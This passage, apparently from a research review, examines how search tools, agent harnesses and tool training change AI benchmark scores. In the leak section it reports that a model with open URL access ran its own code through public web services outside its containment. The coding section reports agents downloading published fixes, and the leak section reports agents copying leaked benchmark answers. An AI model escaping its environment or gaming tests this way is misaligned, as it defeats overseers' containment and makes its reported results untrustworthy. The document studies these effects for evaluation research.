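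The table shows the percentage scores of Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, with and without search. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, show its score on questions with no detected answer leak and the share of questions with a detected leak.

| Question set | No search | Search | Search, no leaked answer | Questions with leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
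| MedQA | 89.0 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 2.7 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 7.7 |
| MedMCQA | 72.5 | 87.3 | 84.7 | 24.3 |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 0.9 |
| HLE, 149 questions | 15.4 | 24.8 | 23.3 | 2.0 |
| Medbullets | 73.2 | 76.2 | 75.8 | 3.0 |

Excluding the leaked questions lowers the scores by less than 3 points, even on MedMCQA, where nearly a quarter of the answers leaked. Most of the gain from search remains. The leaks may have a larger effect than this, because the detector missed some of them and agents may find more on hard questions, where they search longer.

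Wang and colleagues report score inflation of up to 4% on the HLE questions. This figure matches the difference between the agent's overall score and its score of 20.8% on questions where no suspicious web address came up. But 4 points is probably an overestimate, because search added 14 correct answers and only 3 of the 149 questions had a detected answer leak.

A leak also doesn't always change the result. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it could evidently answer most of those 60 without the leak.

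Anthropic has corrected some of its own BrowseComp scores for leaks. It found that a multi-agent version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 had solved 11 problems in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the sources and reran those problems, the system still solved 5 of them, and its score on the whole benchmark fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Claude Opus 4.6 still solved 8 of 11 flagged problems, and Anthropic lowered its score from 86.81% to 86.57%. So an agent that finds a leaked answer could often have solved the problem without it.

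For HLE, Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the test, has a model review every transcript, and marks an answer wrong if the agent took it from such a site. It also restricts which pages a model can fetch. In internal testing, a model that could open any URL was able to run its own code through public web services, outside the environment meant to contain it. An unrestricted "search" tool may therefore supply computation as well as text.

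Leaked answers make the gain from a tool harder to interpret. If an agent finds the answer during the test, the gain grows because the tool supplied the conclusion, though it can seem to have supplied only facts for the model to reason with. Answers seen in training shrink the gain because they leave less for the tool to add. HLE has been public since early 2025 and Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, so answers seen in training could partly explain the small gain in the last row of the HLE table.

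What counts as a leak isn't always clear. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the MedQA sample but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Finding the source article spoils the question as a test of reasoning, but a doctor with the same question would use the tool to find that article.

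### Whose competence is the search?

One could argue that an agent's success at search should be credited to the model even when every fact comes from outside it, because the model chose the queries and evaluated the sources. Historians likewise get credit for books they base on archival documents that other people wrote.

The questions about recent events support the part of this view that concerns queries. Their writers rejected any question whose answer appeared in the first three pages of results when they searched for the question's text. A simple program that pasted each question into a search engine and copied from the results would therefore score close to zero, and the models alone score below 2%. Together, model and search engine reach 28% to 43%, so answering these questions is a joint capability, unlike looking up the swimming pool, which is a supplied one. All 11 models had the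 same tools and harness, so the differences between their scores come from the models.

*LiveBrowseComp* treats it as a weakness that so many queries start from the model's own guesses, but experts also search this way. A doctor with a puzzling patient looks up the likely diagnoses first. A guess from memory narrows the search and does harm only if the agent ignores evidence against it.

The index also affects how much of the searching the model has to do. A perfect index would return the right documents even for a clumsy query, and GPT-4.1's rise from 14.58% to 93.49% shows how much that could help. Researchers can also leave more of the work to the model by removing the index. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), agents search the BrowseComp-Plus documents with ordinary terminal commands, so the model must decide what counts as a match.

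The evidence that models judge sources well is weaker. They used less than a third of the useful evidence they retrieved, and they lost most of their correct answers when the results contained only irrelevant and misleading pages. Their success with leaked answers doesn't show good judgment either, since copying a correct answer from a page takes no more skill than copying a wrong one.

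## Agent harnesses in programming and games

The search agents in *LiveBrowseComp* all used the same harness. Coding agents run in many competing harnesses, which companies advertise as solving more problems with the same model. Some studies from 2026 find that changing the harness moves a model's score by about one percentage point, while others report differences of 20 to 50 points.

### What a coding harness does

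Most of these studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in real software projects, or a benchmark modeled on it. The agent receives a problem report and the project's code repository. Hidden tests then check the agent's changes.

The model works on the repository through commands that the harness runs. In a typical run, the model searches for a function named in the report, reads the file, changes a few lines, runs the project's tests, reads the error message and tries again. The harness also determines how much of a long file or test log to show, what to cut when the context fills up, and when to stop.

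One of the simplest harnesses is mini-SWE-agent, which SWE-bench uses to compare models on equal terms. It gives the model only a command line, and a run ends if its history outgrows the context. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and shorten the history automatically. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) counted the tokens of instructions and tool descriptions that each harness sends with every step: about 16,600 for Claude Code, 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

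### Working access and better access

The largest effect in this literature comes from giving a model a usable way to submit its work. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, on 350 programming problems, using two different adapters to connect it to the benchmark. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text format that lists each changed line with its position in the file. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly, and the benchmark's software produced the patch. GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of the problems with the minimal adapter and 71.2% with the full one.

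With the minimal adapter, 69.1% of the patches could not be applied because of formatting errors such as wrong line numbers. Of the patches that applied, about 62% solved the problem, compared with about 72% for the full adapter. Most of the 52-point gain therefore seems to have come from delivering fixes the model could already work out, although the patches that applied may have been for easier problems. The adapter contains nothing about any particular bug, so this gain was elicited capability.

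A model can also lose access by running out of context. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to a context of 20,480 tokens, four-fifths of which would be filled by Claude Code's standing instructions. The model solved 43 of 169 problems with a harness that kept the whole conversation, and 72 with one that shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. Many current models have contexts of up to a million tokens, so this gain is weak evidence of how they would do on tasks of ordinary length.

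Neither experiment compares two harnesses that both work well, which is the choice most developers face. The evidence for large effects between such harnesses is weaker.

### Reruns as a yardstick

Bjarnason and colleagues found that rerunning an unchanged setup can change a coding agent's score by up to 6 points. Liu and Han therefore ran the same setups more than once and used the differences between runs as a yardstick.

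Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. All seven attempted the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted most of the rest. In early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts, so they discarded those runs and cut off network access. The table shows how much two runs on the 45 hard problems differed. The second column gives the median share of problems that one run solved and the other didn't. The third gives the overlap between the files the agents edited, where 1 means identical sets.

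| What changed between runs | Different outcome | Overlap in edited files |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 0.80 |
| The harness | 13% | 0.79 |
| The model | 26% | 0.74 |

Switching harnesses changed which problems were solved about as much as rerunning the same harness did, and no harness seemed to reliably solve problems that the others did not. In a test with two Qwen models, pairs of harnesses disagreed on 12 problems in both of two runs, meaning that one harness solved the problem and the other did not. The same harness succeeded both times on 5 of these problems, and the successful harness switched on the other 7. When Liu and Han compared the two models instead, the same model succeeded both times on 10 of 15 such problems.

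A test with only 45 problems would, by their calculation, detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. The larger set of 445 problems can usually detect a difference of 5 points. On that set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. Results from a single run can still be misleading, even on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run, but in the second OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points. The difference was no longer significant when both runs were combined.

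Two larger effects remained, and they went in opposite directions, so a developer who tested only one of the two models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses, probably because the model sometimes reached the limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when this happens, but OpenCode doesn't, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard problems in two runs, but by less than 2 points on the larger set.

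### Small averages in other studies

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and with one run per task, chance could explain nearly all of that difference. Token use varied far more. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source harness.

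A small average difference between harnesses can hide large effects that cancel out. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 80 private tasks, running each model in its own company's harness and in a neutral one, deepagents. Opus solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. But Opus did 9 points worse in Anthropic's harness than in deepagents on the 61 repository tasks, and 24 points better on the 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern, because it solved every contest problem in both harnesses.

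Arjmandi's harnesses differed partly in speed. Opus hit the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs with the neutral harness and in only one with Anthropic's. In 11 of those 32 runs, the agent had already written a correct fix but was still working. If Arjmandi had counted every timeout as a failure, the neutral harness's score would have fallen from 50% to about 43%, below the score for Anthropic's harness.

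The tasks can also be too easy to reveal a difference between harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. GLM-5.3's scores varied by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7, but both models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness and had little room to improve. Inkling, the weakest of the three, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. Across all runs, the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The model's share is low partly because all three models solved most of the tasks.

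Two other groups repeated their runs and also found small effects. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports that researchers at UC Berkeley and Arena tried seven models in three harnesses and found differences of only a few points. GitHub, which sells its own harness, ran each combination at least five times and found that differences between harnesses with the same model were no larger than the variation between runs.

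### Where the large swings come from

Liu and Han trace the claims of large effects to a few papers. One is *Harness-Bench* (2026), in which six harnesses differed by 23.8 points with the same group of models. Another is by Zheng and colleagues, who fixed the adapter problem and then tested seven harnesses with three models. They averaged three runs of each combination, so rerun noise is unlikely to explain their results. The best and worst harnesses differed by 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest model, and by about 10 points with each of the other two.

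Much of this range comes from one harness design, GenericAgent, which was built to use few tokens and came last with all three models. Excluding GenericAgent and a modified version of it reduces the range to about 10 points for Qwen 3.6-flash and to 4 and 6 points for the other two models. These differences are still real, but closer to those in the studies that found small effects.

Strong models' scores can also vary widely between harnesses. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two of the strongest models solved in each harness.

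| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 |
| Pi | 30.2 | 60.3 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 |
| The company's own | 49.2 | 55.6 |

Of 63 tasks, Claude solved 17 more in OpenHands than in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra solved 7 fewer. Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so the smaller differences may be noise, but a difference of 17 is hard to attribute to luck.

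Their records suggest that results depend heavily on how a harness reports failures. In ten pairs of runs that they examined closely, the model itself started 180 of 192 responses to an error, so it could usually attempt a repair if it learned of the error. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, so if one hangs, the model receives no message and the run stalls. This happened in 34 runs on two of the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra avoided this problem by setting its own time limits on most commands. The weakness in OpenHands is that it stops a run after several identical failed actions. This ended 48 runs in which Kimi K3 kept sending the same incomplete edit. These cases involve several models and benchmarks, so they explain only part of Claude's 27-point gap.

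### Do harness gains shrink as models improve?

Harnesses may mainly help weak models, which would reconcile these results. Public leaderboard scores are consistent with this explanation. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands solved 13.6 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than mini-SWE-agent. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4, the two harnesses' scores listed in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) differ by 5.5 points. But different teams submitted these scores, and there is less room for improvement as scores approach 100%.

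*Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Jain, 2026), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes a more direct test. Agents built the same web service ten times with an extra harness that checked their work as they went, and ten times without it. A version succeeded only if it passed all 178 tests in a separate set. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, succeeded 3 times out of 10 without the harness and 10 out of 10 with it. The stronger GPT-6 Sol succeeded every time with or without the harness, so adding it only made the work about seven times as expensive.

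This experiment can't show that strong models can do without a harness, because Sol had no failures on this task for a harness to fix. Luna's gain was not purely elicited, because the agents with the harness received detailed specifications and examples that the others lacked. A test with those documents but without the checks would show how much the information contributed.

More capable models may depend less on their developer's own harness. Ramp, a finance-software company, ran 13 models in their developers' harnesses and in a generic one, and *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compared the gaps with the models' scores on a general intelligence index. GPT-6 Luna dropped 9.8 points in the generic harness, while Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model listed, dropped only 0.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. The trend is suggestive but falls just short of the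 usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the index accounts for only about 30% of the variation. For example, GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly the same index score, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8.

The effect of a harness also depends on the type of task. Hu and colleagues ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. When the task was to fix a reported problem, the more elaborate OpenCode helped weaker models most. On more open-ended work, such as writing a whole program, only the stronger models could use it reliably. The first pattern looks like elicitation, while the second looks more like a joint capability, since the extra features help only a model competent enough to use them.

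How often a model makes mistakes that a simple rule would prevent may predict its gains from a harness better than its overall strength does. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) let three models rewrite their own harnesses after studying failed attempts, then tested the new harnesses on new problems in eight programming languages. The rewritten harnesses mostly corrected procedural mistakes, such as editing the test files, submitting code that didn't compile or not running the relevant test. GPT-5-mini rarely made these mistakes and gained little in any language. None of the three models gained much in Python, where they already followed the rules. These gains count as elicited capability, because a reminder to compile the code helps only a model that can fix the errors it then sees.

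The same explanation may account for part of the large swing in Claude's Terminal-Bench score. A model that is strong overall can still depend on its harness to interrupt a command that never finishes. Harnesses should help less as models learn to avoid particular mistakes, but harder and longer tasks may expose new ones.

### Ready-made components that lower scores

Adding features to a harness can also make an agent worse. Hu and colleagues started from mini-SWE-agent and added one component at a time, then tested each version on 200 tasks that required writing a whole program. Structured tools for reading and editing files helped most consistently. A general set of subagents, which are extra copies of the model with roles such as "architecture design" or "test generation", could lower the score. Subagents helped when they were designed for this type of task, for example to compare the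 new program's behavior with the original's.

Automatically shortening the context could also lower scores, although it had helped greatly in Lewis's experiment. In Hu and colleagues' version, shortening began only when the history approached 350,000 tokens, about 17 times Lewis's entire context. Shortening helps when the model would otherwise run out of space, but when there is plenty of room, it may only remove details the model still needs. An overall gain can hide a harmful component. With all the components together, scores still rose by 7.4 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

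### Hand-built aids for games

A game-playing harness can take over more of the task than a coding harness, because its builders often know the game. In 2025, an independent developer, Joel Zhang, connected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to the role-playing game *Pokémon Blue*, and the system finished the game. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, the model had trouble reading the screen. The harness therefore took information from the game's memory and gave it to the model as text, which supplied much of the perception a human player needs.

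Zhang's harness also included a "pathfinder" for mazes and a helper for boulder-pushing puzzles. Both were copies of Gemini with their own prompts rather than specialized software, so the routes and solutions came from the model. This part of the harness elicited planning, much as the four prompts in the cognitive-tools experiment elicited mathematical reasoning. An ordinary route-finding program would have supplied the routes instead.

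A harness that helps a model in one game may not help it in another. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2026, consists of small grid games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The foundation's technical report compares Claude Opus 4.6 with and without a hand-built harness from Duke University. On a variant of one game, the harness raised the score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% both with and without it.

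The first result shows that the model could play that game well with the right support, but not whether the support elicited a general skill or supplied an approach that happened to suit the game. The second result suggests that it supplied an approach, though two games are too few to settle the question, and the second game may have been harder. Running the Duke harness with a much weaker model on the first game would help separate the two explanations.

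## Training with tools and then taking them away

The harnesses in the last section left the model's weights unchanged, so they helped only while they were in use. A tool can have a lasting effect if developers train the model on the tool's output. For example, a calculator can produce millions of correct multiplications, and a model trained on them may learn to multiply well enough not to need the calculator. This process, in which a model learns to do a task without the tool it first used, is called *internalization*.

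A model trained with a calculator may learn three things. It may learn to do the arithmetic itself. It may learn when to call the calculator and what to type into it, which is useless once the calculator is gone. It may also get better at reasoning in general because it practiced on thousands of problems. Testing the model without the calculator shows whether it learned more than how to make calls. To distinguish learned arithmetic from general improvement, researchers also need a second model that had the same training without the calculator.

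### Toolformer with its tools disabled

*Toolformer* (2023) describes an early test with both comparisons. The researchers inserted tool calls and their results into ordinary web text, keeping a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict. They trained GPT-J, an open language model, on this text and a second copy on the same text without the calls. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of arithmetic word problems and a set of questions about dates.

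| Test | Before training | Trained without calls | Trained with calls, tools disabled | Trained with calls, tools on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv | 7.5 | 9.6 | 14.8 | 40.4 |
| SVAMP | 5.2 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 29.4 |
| MAWPS | 9.9 | 9.3 | 15.0 | 44.0 |
| Dates | 3.9 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 |

The researchers suggest that the model's own arithmetic improved because it had read many calculations with their results. The effect was small. With the tools off, the model kept only about a sixth of its advantage over the second copy on ASDiv. But the training text contained at most a few thousand calculator calls, so more examples might have improved its arithmetic further.

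Using the tools well also took skill. In a separate test of smaller models, those with fewer than about 775 million parameters did no better with most of the tools than without them.

### Learning to predict what a program will do

In *Reasoning Like Program Executors*, Pi, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained models on programs for mathematics, logic and database queries, together with the programs' results. The models then did better on six sets of reasoning questions in ordinary language. Since the test questions weren't programs, this looks more like an improvement in general reasoning than like learning to run programs.

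More recent training also includes the steps in between. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) ran about 30 million Python functions and recorded the variables as each one ran. A separate model turned the records into prose explanations, and the researchers discarded any that ended in the wrong output. They then tested two Qwen models on CruxEval, which asks what a short Python function returns. Training with the explanations raised the score from 48.5% to 75.5% for the model with 7 billion parameters, and from 37.5% to 68.0% for the one with 3 billion. This closed about half of the gap to an interpreter, which would score 100% because the correct answer is whatever Python returns. Meta's Code World Model, which also trained on records of running programs, gets 94.0% by reasoning in prose, according to *CWM* (2025).

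This skill can partly replace an interpreter when a model checks its own programs. Maimon and colleagues trained one version of Meta's model only to solve programming problems, and it solved 60.8% of a test set. Another version, which they also trained to predict outputs, solved 63.2% when it simulated the tests and revised its programs, and 65.3% when it saw real test results. Simulated tests therefore gave about half the gain that real ones did. But Qwen3-32B, which hadn't had this training, scored 10.6 points lower when it simulated tests and revised than when it simply answered. It often predicted the wrong output and ignored the feedback.

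### Absorbing tools for vision

In *SpatialCLI*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish learning to call a tool from learning to do what the tool does. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model four specialist programs, which locate objects, trace their outlines, measure distances, and estimate which way objects or cameras are facing. To find the farthest of three teddy bears, for example, the model can outline all three and then measure the distance to each.

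The researchers collected successful runs and used them for training in two forms. One form kept the tool calls, while the other replaced them with reasoning that stated the tools' findings as if the model had seen them itself. The table shows the scores on 516 multiple-choice questions.

| Training material | With tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 35.3 |
| Final answers only | 52.1 | 52.7 |
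| Runs with tool calls only | 89.0 | 42.2 |
| Rewritten reasoning only | 62.6 | 71.1 |
| Both forms of the runs | 91.3 | 72.7 |

Training on tool calls mostly taught the model to use the tools, since its score rose 22.5 points with them and only 7 without. Training on final answers raised the score without tools by 17 points, but the answers contained no tool output, so that gain may have come from practice with this type of question. The rewritten reasoning added another 18 points, which is the best evidence that the model absorbed some of what the tools do.

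The size of the effect may be specific to this test, because the researchers used specialist vision programs to help build the questions. On questions about camera motion from another benchmark, the same model scored 27.0% before training. After training, it scored 39.2% with tools and 35.1% without them.

A model can also get better at a visual task without learning anything from a tool. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) compares models trained with and without a tool for enlarging parts of an image. Both kinds had nearly the same accuracy when tested without the tool, so most of the improvement without the tool must have come from the training in general.

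Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-to-Self*, looked for absorption on questions that a model had failed by itself but could answer when it saw a tool's output. They trained one copy of the model with tools and one without, then measured the share of these questions that only the tool-trained copy could answer unaided. Where the tool contributed only computation, this share peaked at 19% and fell to 14% by the end of training. Part of it may be chance, because two training runs rarely solve exactly the same questions.

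Training the model to write out what the tool would have returned raised the share to 42%. The training began with real software for reading text, reading charts and finding objects, then gradually replaced its output with the model's own predictions. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, the model scored 69.7% before training and 81.2% without tools afterwards, compared with 75.1% after ordinary training without tools. Switching the tools off after training lowered the average score across the benchmarks by less than 1.6%.

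Cui and colleagues argue that this goes beyond elicitation, because the trained model stayed ahead of the original even when both had 256 attempts at each question. But the original model had none of the extra training, so the comparison doesn't show that the tools were responsible.

### Mathematics without the interpreter

In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (May 2026), Cheng, Zhang and colleagues describe a training recipe meant to teach reasoning models to use Python while keeping or improving their skill without it. They collected a stronger model's solutions to problems on which Python had helped that model, and mixed in solutions written entirely in text. After training on these, the models practiced on olympiad-level problems and were rewarded only for correct final answers. The table shows results on two sets of competition problems, in percent.

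| Model | Test | Before training | After, with Python | After, without Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 82.5 | 96.7 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | BeyondAIME | 54.3 | 71.3 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | AIME 2025 | 88.8 | 99.2 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | BeyondAIME | 65.9 | 82.5 | 71.0 |

On BeyondAIME, between a quarter and a third of the gain remained without Python. The smaller model's drop on AIME was one problem out of 30. These results show that a model can learn to use an interpreter without becoming worse at mathematics, but not that it learned to do what the interpreter does. The unaided gains could come from the text-only solutions or from practice on hard problems, and the researchers did not report results for a model trained the same way without Python.

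### Learning the manual

"Tool-internalized reasoning" differs from training with tools and then taking them away, because the model still calls the tools. A model usually reads a description of each tool in its prompt, but thousands of descriptions don't fit. In *TInR* (April 2026), Xu, Li and colleagues proposed training the descriptions into the weights instead. They gave each tool its own new token, then trained a model to produce the token from the description, the description from the token, and the right calls from a user's request.

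On 580 new requests from the same collections as the training data, the model produced exactly the right calls 57.2% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the best system that looked up the descriptions. On 1,996 requests from a different collection, the scores fell to 26.0% and 17.5%. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies the same approach for small models and a fixed set of tools.

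The model in these experiments still calls the tools. A model that has memorized the description of a weather service can request tomorrow's forecast for Paris, but the forecast comes from the service, so the model can't answer if the service is disconnected.

### A multiplication, a hash and tomorrow's news

Three examples show how much of a tool's function a model could absorb. The first is the multiplication from the start, 48,273 times 9,164. There are 810 million ways to pair a five-digit number with a four-digit one, so a model trained on a calculator's answers will rarely meet a pair it has seen before and has to learn a method. Long multiplication takes 20 single-digit products and some additions. If the model gets one product in a thousand wrong and makes no other mistakes, it will be right 98% of the time. Multiplying two 40-digit numbers takes 1,600 products, so at the same error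 rate the model will be right only 20% of the time. Better training can lower the error rate, but a calculator will still be more accurate on long enough numbers. Maimon and colleagues name multiplying large numbers and computing logarithms as the main weakness of their simulated execution.

The second example is SHA-256, the cryptographic hash function that Lin and Xu compare to their random oracle. Changing one letter of the input changes about half of the 256 bits of the resulting code. Nobody knows a pattern that would let a model guess the code for a new input from examples of other inputs and codes. A model could learn the public procedure instead, but even a short input takes more than 2,000 operations on 32-bit numbers. A model that made one mistake in a thousand operations would get the code right about 10% of the time. Some uses of a hash are harder still, such as finding an input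 whose code begins with 40 zeros. This takes about a trillion attempts, which a computer can make but no model could write out.

The third example is tomorrow's football results. A search engine will be able to return them once the matches are over, but no training today can put them in a model's weights. The model can learn to guess the results or to search for them. Toolformer had the same problem with dates. It needed the current date to work out what day of the week it was 30 days ago, and without its calendar tool it was nearly always wrong.

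Internalization therefore has two limits, computation and information. A model can absorb a tool's function only as far as it can carry out the steps itself, within its layers and the text it has room to write, without too many mistakes. The experiment with random formulas by Koplow and colleagues shows that this limit still matters for leading models in 2026, which almost never solved the largest problems without code. A model also can't reproduce output that depends on facts missing from both its weights and its input. Even when facts are available for training, the weights can store only a limited number of them.

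Cui and colleagues directly tested whether missing information limits absorption. A vision model usually receives a shrunken copy of a large photograph, while its tools can open the original. The researchers reran the tools on the shrunken copy to see whether they still corrected the model's answer. If they did, the model had received the necessary detail and the tool only had to process it. On these questions, absorption reached 19%. On questions where the tools needed the original photograph, it stayed at about 2%, which the researchers regard as noise. When they gave the model a sharper copy, absorption on those questions rose almost to the level of the others. Whether a model can absorb a tool can therefore depend on the resolution of the image it receives.

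### Does training with tools weaken unaided skill?

Training with a tool might also make a model worse without it. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment Cheng and colleagues ran while developing their recipe. When they trained the smaller model only on solutions that used Python, its unaided score on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. When they added text-only solutions to the training, the score fell only to 49.0%.

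Much of this loss seems to come from a bad habit rather than lost knowledge. Without Python, the model kept writing programs, made up their output and continued from it. In 44% of its attempts it ran out of space before finishing, which never happened before the training. If all of those attempts count as wrong, it got about 61% of the rest right. The problems it finished were probably easier on average, but a model that had forgotten its mathematics would be unlikely to do so well. The same habit may explain why the model trained by Bai and colleagues, described earlier, did so much worse when nothing ran its code.

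*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) gives evidence against a general loss of ability without tools after training with them. It describes a training method that evaluates each segment of a solution separately, so that the model learns which tool calls are worthwhile. On grade-school word problems without tools, one model scored 91.6% before this training and 91.4% after it, and another went from 85.3% to 85.6%. These problems are easy for current models, so the test could miss a loss on harder ones.

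*AdaTIR* (2026) reports that a model trained to avoid unnecessary tool calls outscored another tool-trained model by 4.8 percentage points on AIME 2024 when no calls were allowed. The researchers conclude that the model had internalized reasoning from the tool, but the lead could also mean that it had lost less of its ability to reason without tools than the other model had.

Some studies that seem to show a loss of skill measure performance while the tool is present. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that tools lowered Gemini 3's score by 11.49% on simple problems that it could solve without them. The tool-induced myopia that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues describe also appears while models have an interpreter. Just offering a tool can lower a score. When Cheng and colleagues offered Python to the larger Qwen model before training it, its score on BeyondAIME dropped from 66.0% to 58.0%,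 although it made almost no calls. The score recovers when Python is no longer offered, so the model had not lost the skill.

Training a model to work without tools can also make it worse at working with them. When Zhou and colleagues trained their vision model only on rewritten reasoning, its score with tools fell from 66.5% to 62.6%. In their work and in the recipe for mathematics, models kept both skills when the training included examples of both.

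### Why "supplied" needs a date

Before training, the vision model that Zhou and colleagues used scored 35.3% by itself and 66.5% with the specialist programs. Much of that gain was supplied, as defined here, because it depended on measurements the model couldn't make. After training, the model scored 72.7% on the same questions without the programs, more than it had first scored with them. Many of the successes no longer depended on a tool, although the programs hadn't changed.

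A claim that a tool supplies a capability therefore applies to one version of a model. For example, small models in 2025 solved more grade-school problems in prose than Codex had solved with Python in 2022. Such claims can go out of date quickly for tools that compute, because developers can train models on the record of every successful call. They last longer when the calculation is too long to write out without a mistake. When a tool provides new information, later models can learn each fact in training, but they still need the tool for newer facts. A model trained next year may know this week's football results, but it will still have to look up the results from the week in which someone uses it.

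## Forecasting equipped systems from trends in bare models

When a model learns to do a tool's work, the gain from the tool shrinks, even though the equipped system performs as well as before. Forecasters therefore can't predict how future models will do with tools by extending the trend in bare-model scores and adding a fixed number of points.

### A simple formula for the gain

The following formula is an illustration, not a law fitted to data. Suppose a task requires a procedure, such as a short program. Let *q* be the chance that a language model writes a correct procedure, and *r* the chance that it then carries out that procedure in text without a mistake. If an interpreter always runs the procedure correctly, then

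$$\text{bare score}=qr,\qquad \text{equipped score}=q,\qquad \text{gain}=q(1-r)$$

The table follows an imaginary series of models that first get better at writing procedures and then at carrying them out.

| Model | q | r | Bare score | Equipped score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

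Between the first model and the second, the bare score rises by 12 points and the equipped score by 40. Between the second and the third, the bare score triples while the equipped score stays the same. The trend in bare scores can therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate the growth in equipped scores.

A single bare score doesn't determine the equipped score either. A model could score 0.27 with a *q* of 0.9 and an *r* of 0.3, or with those values swapped, and an interpreter would raise its score to 0.9 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. A forecaster needs to measure *r* separately, for example by having models work through programs already known to be correct. Tong and colleagues had models and Python execute the same programs, which gives rough values for both. Their six main models had a *q* of about 0.49 and an *r* of about 0.32. GPT-5.4 had a *q* of about 0.54 and an *r*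 of about 0.77, but on a subset of the problems that may have been easier or harder than the whole.

The formula leaves out errors models make when they call tools. It also treats *r* as fixed for each model, but *r* falls as procedures get longer. Even the third model would therefore gain a lot from an interpreter on long enough problems.

If a tool supplies the entire gain, as a calculator does on forty-digit multiplication, the score instead jumps when developers attach the tool, then stays flat from one model to the next until someone improves the tool. A curve fitted through the scores before and after the jump would show a steady trend where there was only a single jump. The next jump depends on the people who build the tool. Nobody could have used trends in language models to predict the gains in olympiad geometry that came from a faster engine and better rules for adding points to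 a diagram.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit, the computation used to train a model. Their *compute-equivalent gain* takes four steps:

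1. Train a bare model with an amount of compute *C*, used as efficiently as possible, and measure its score *p*.
2. Add the tool to a model trained with the same compute, and measure the new score *p\**.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a bare model would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

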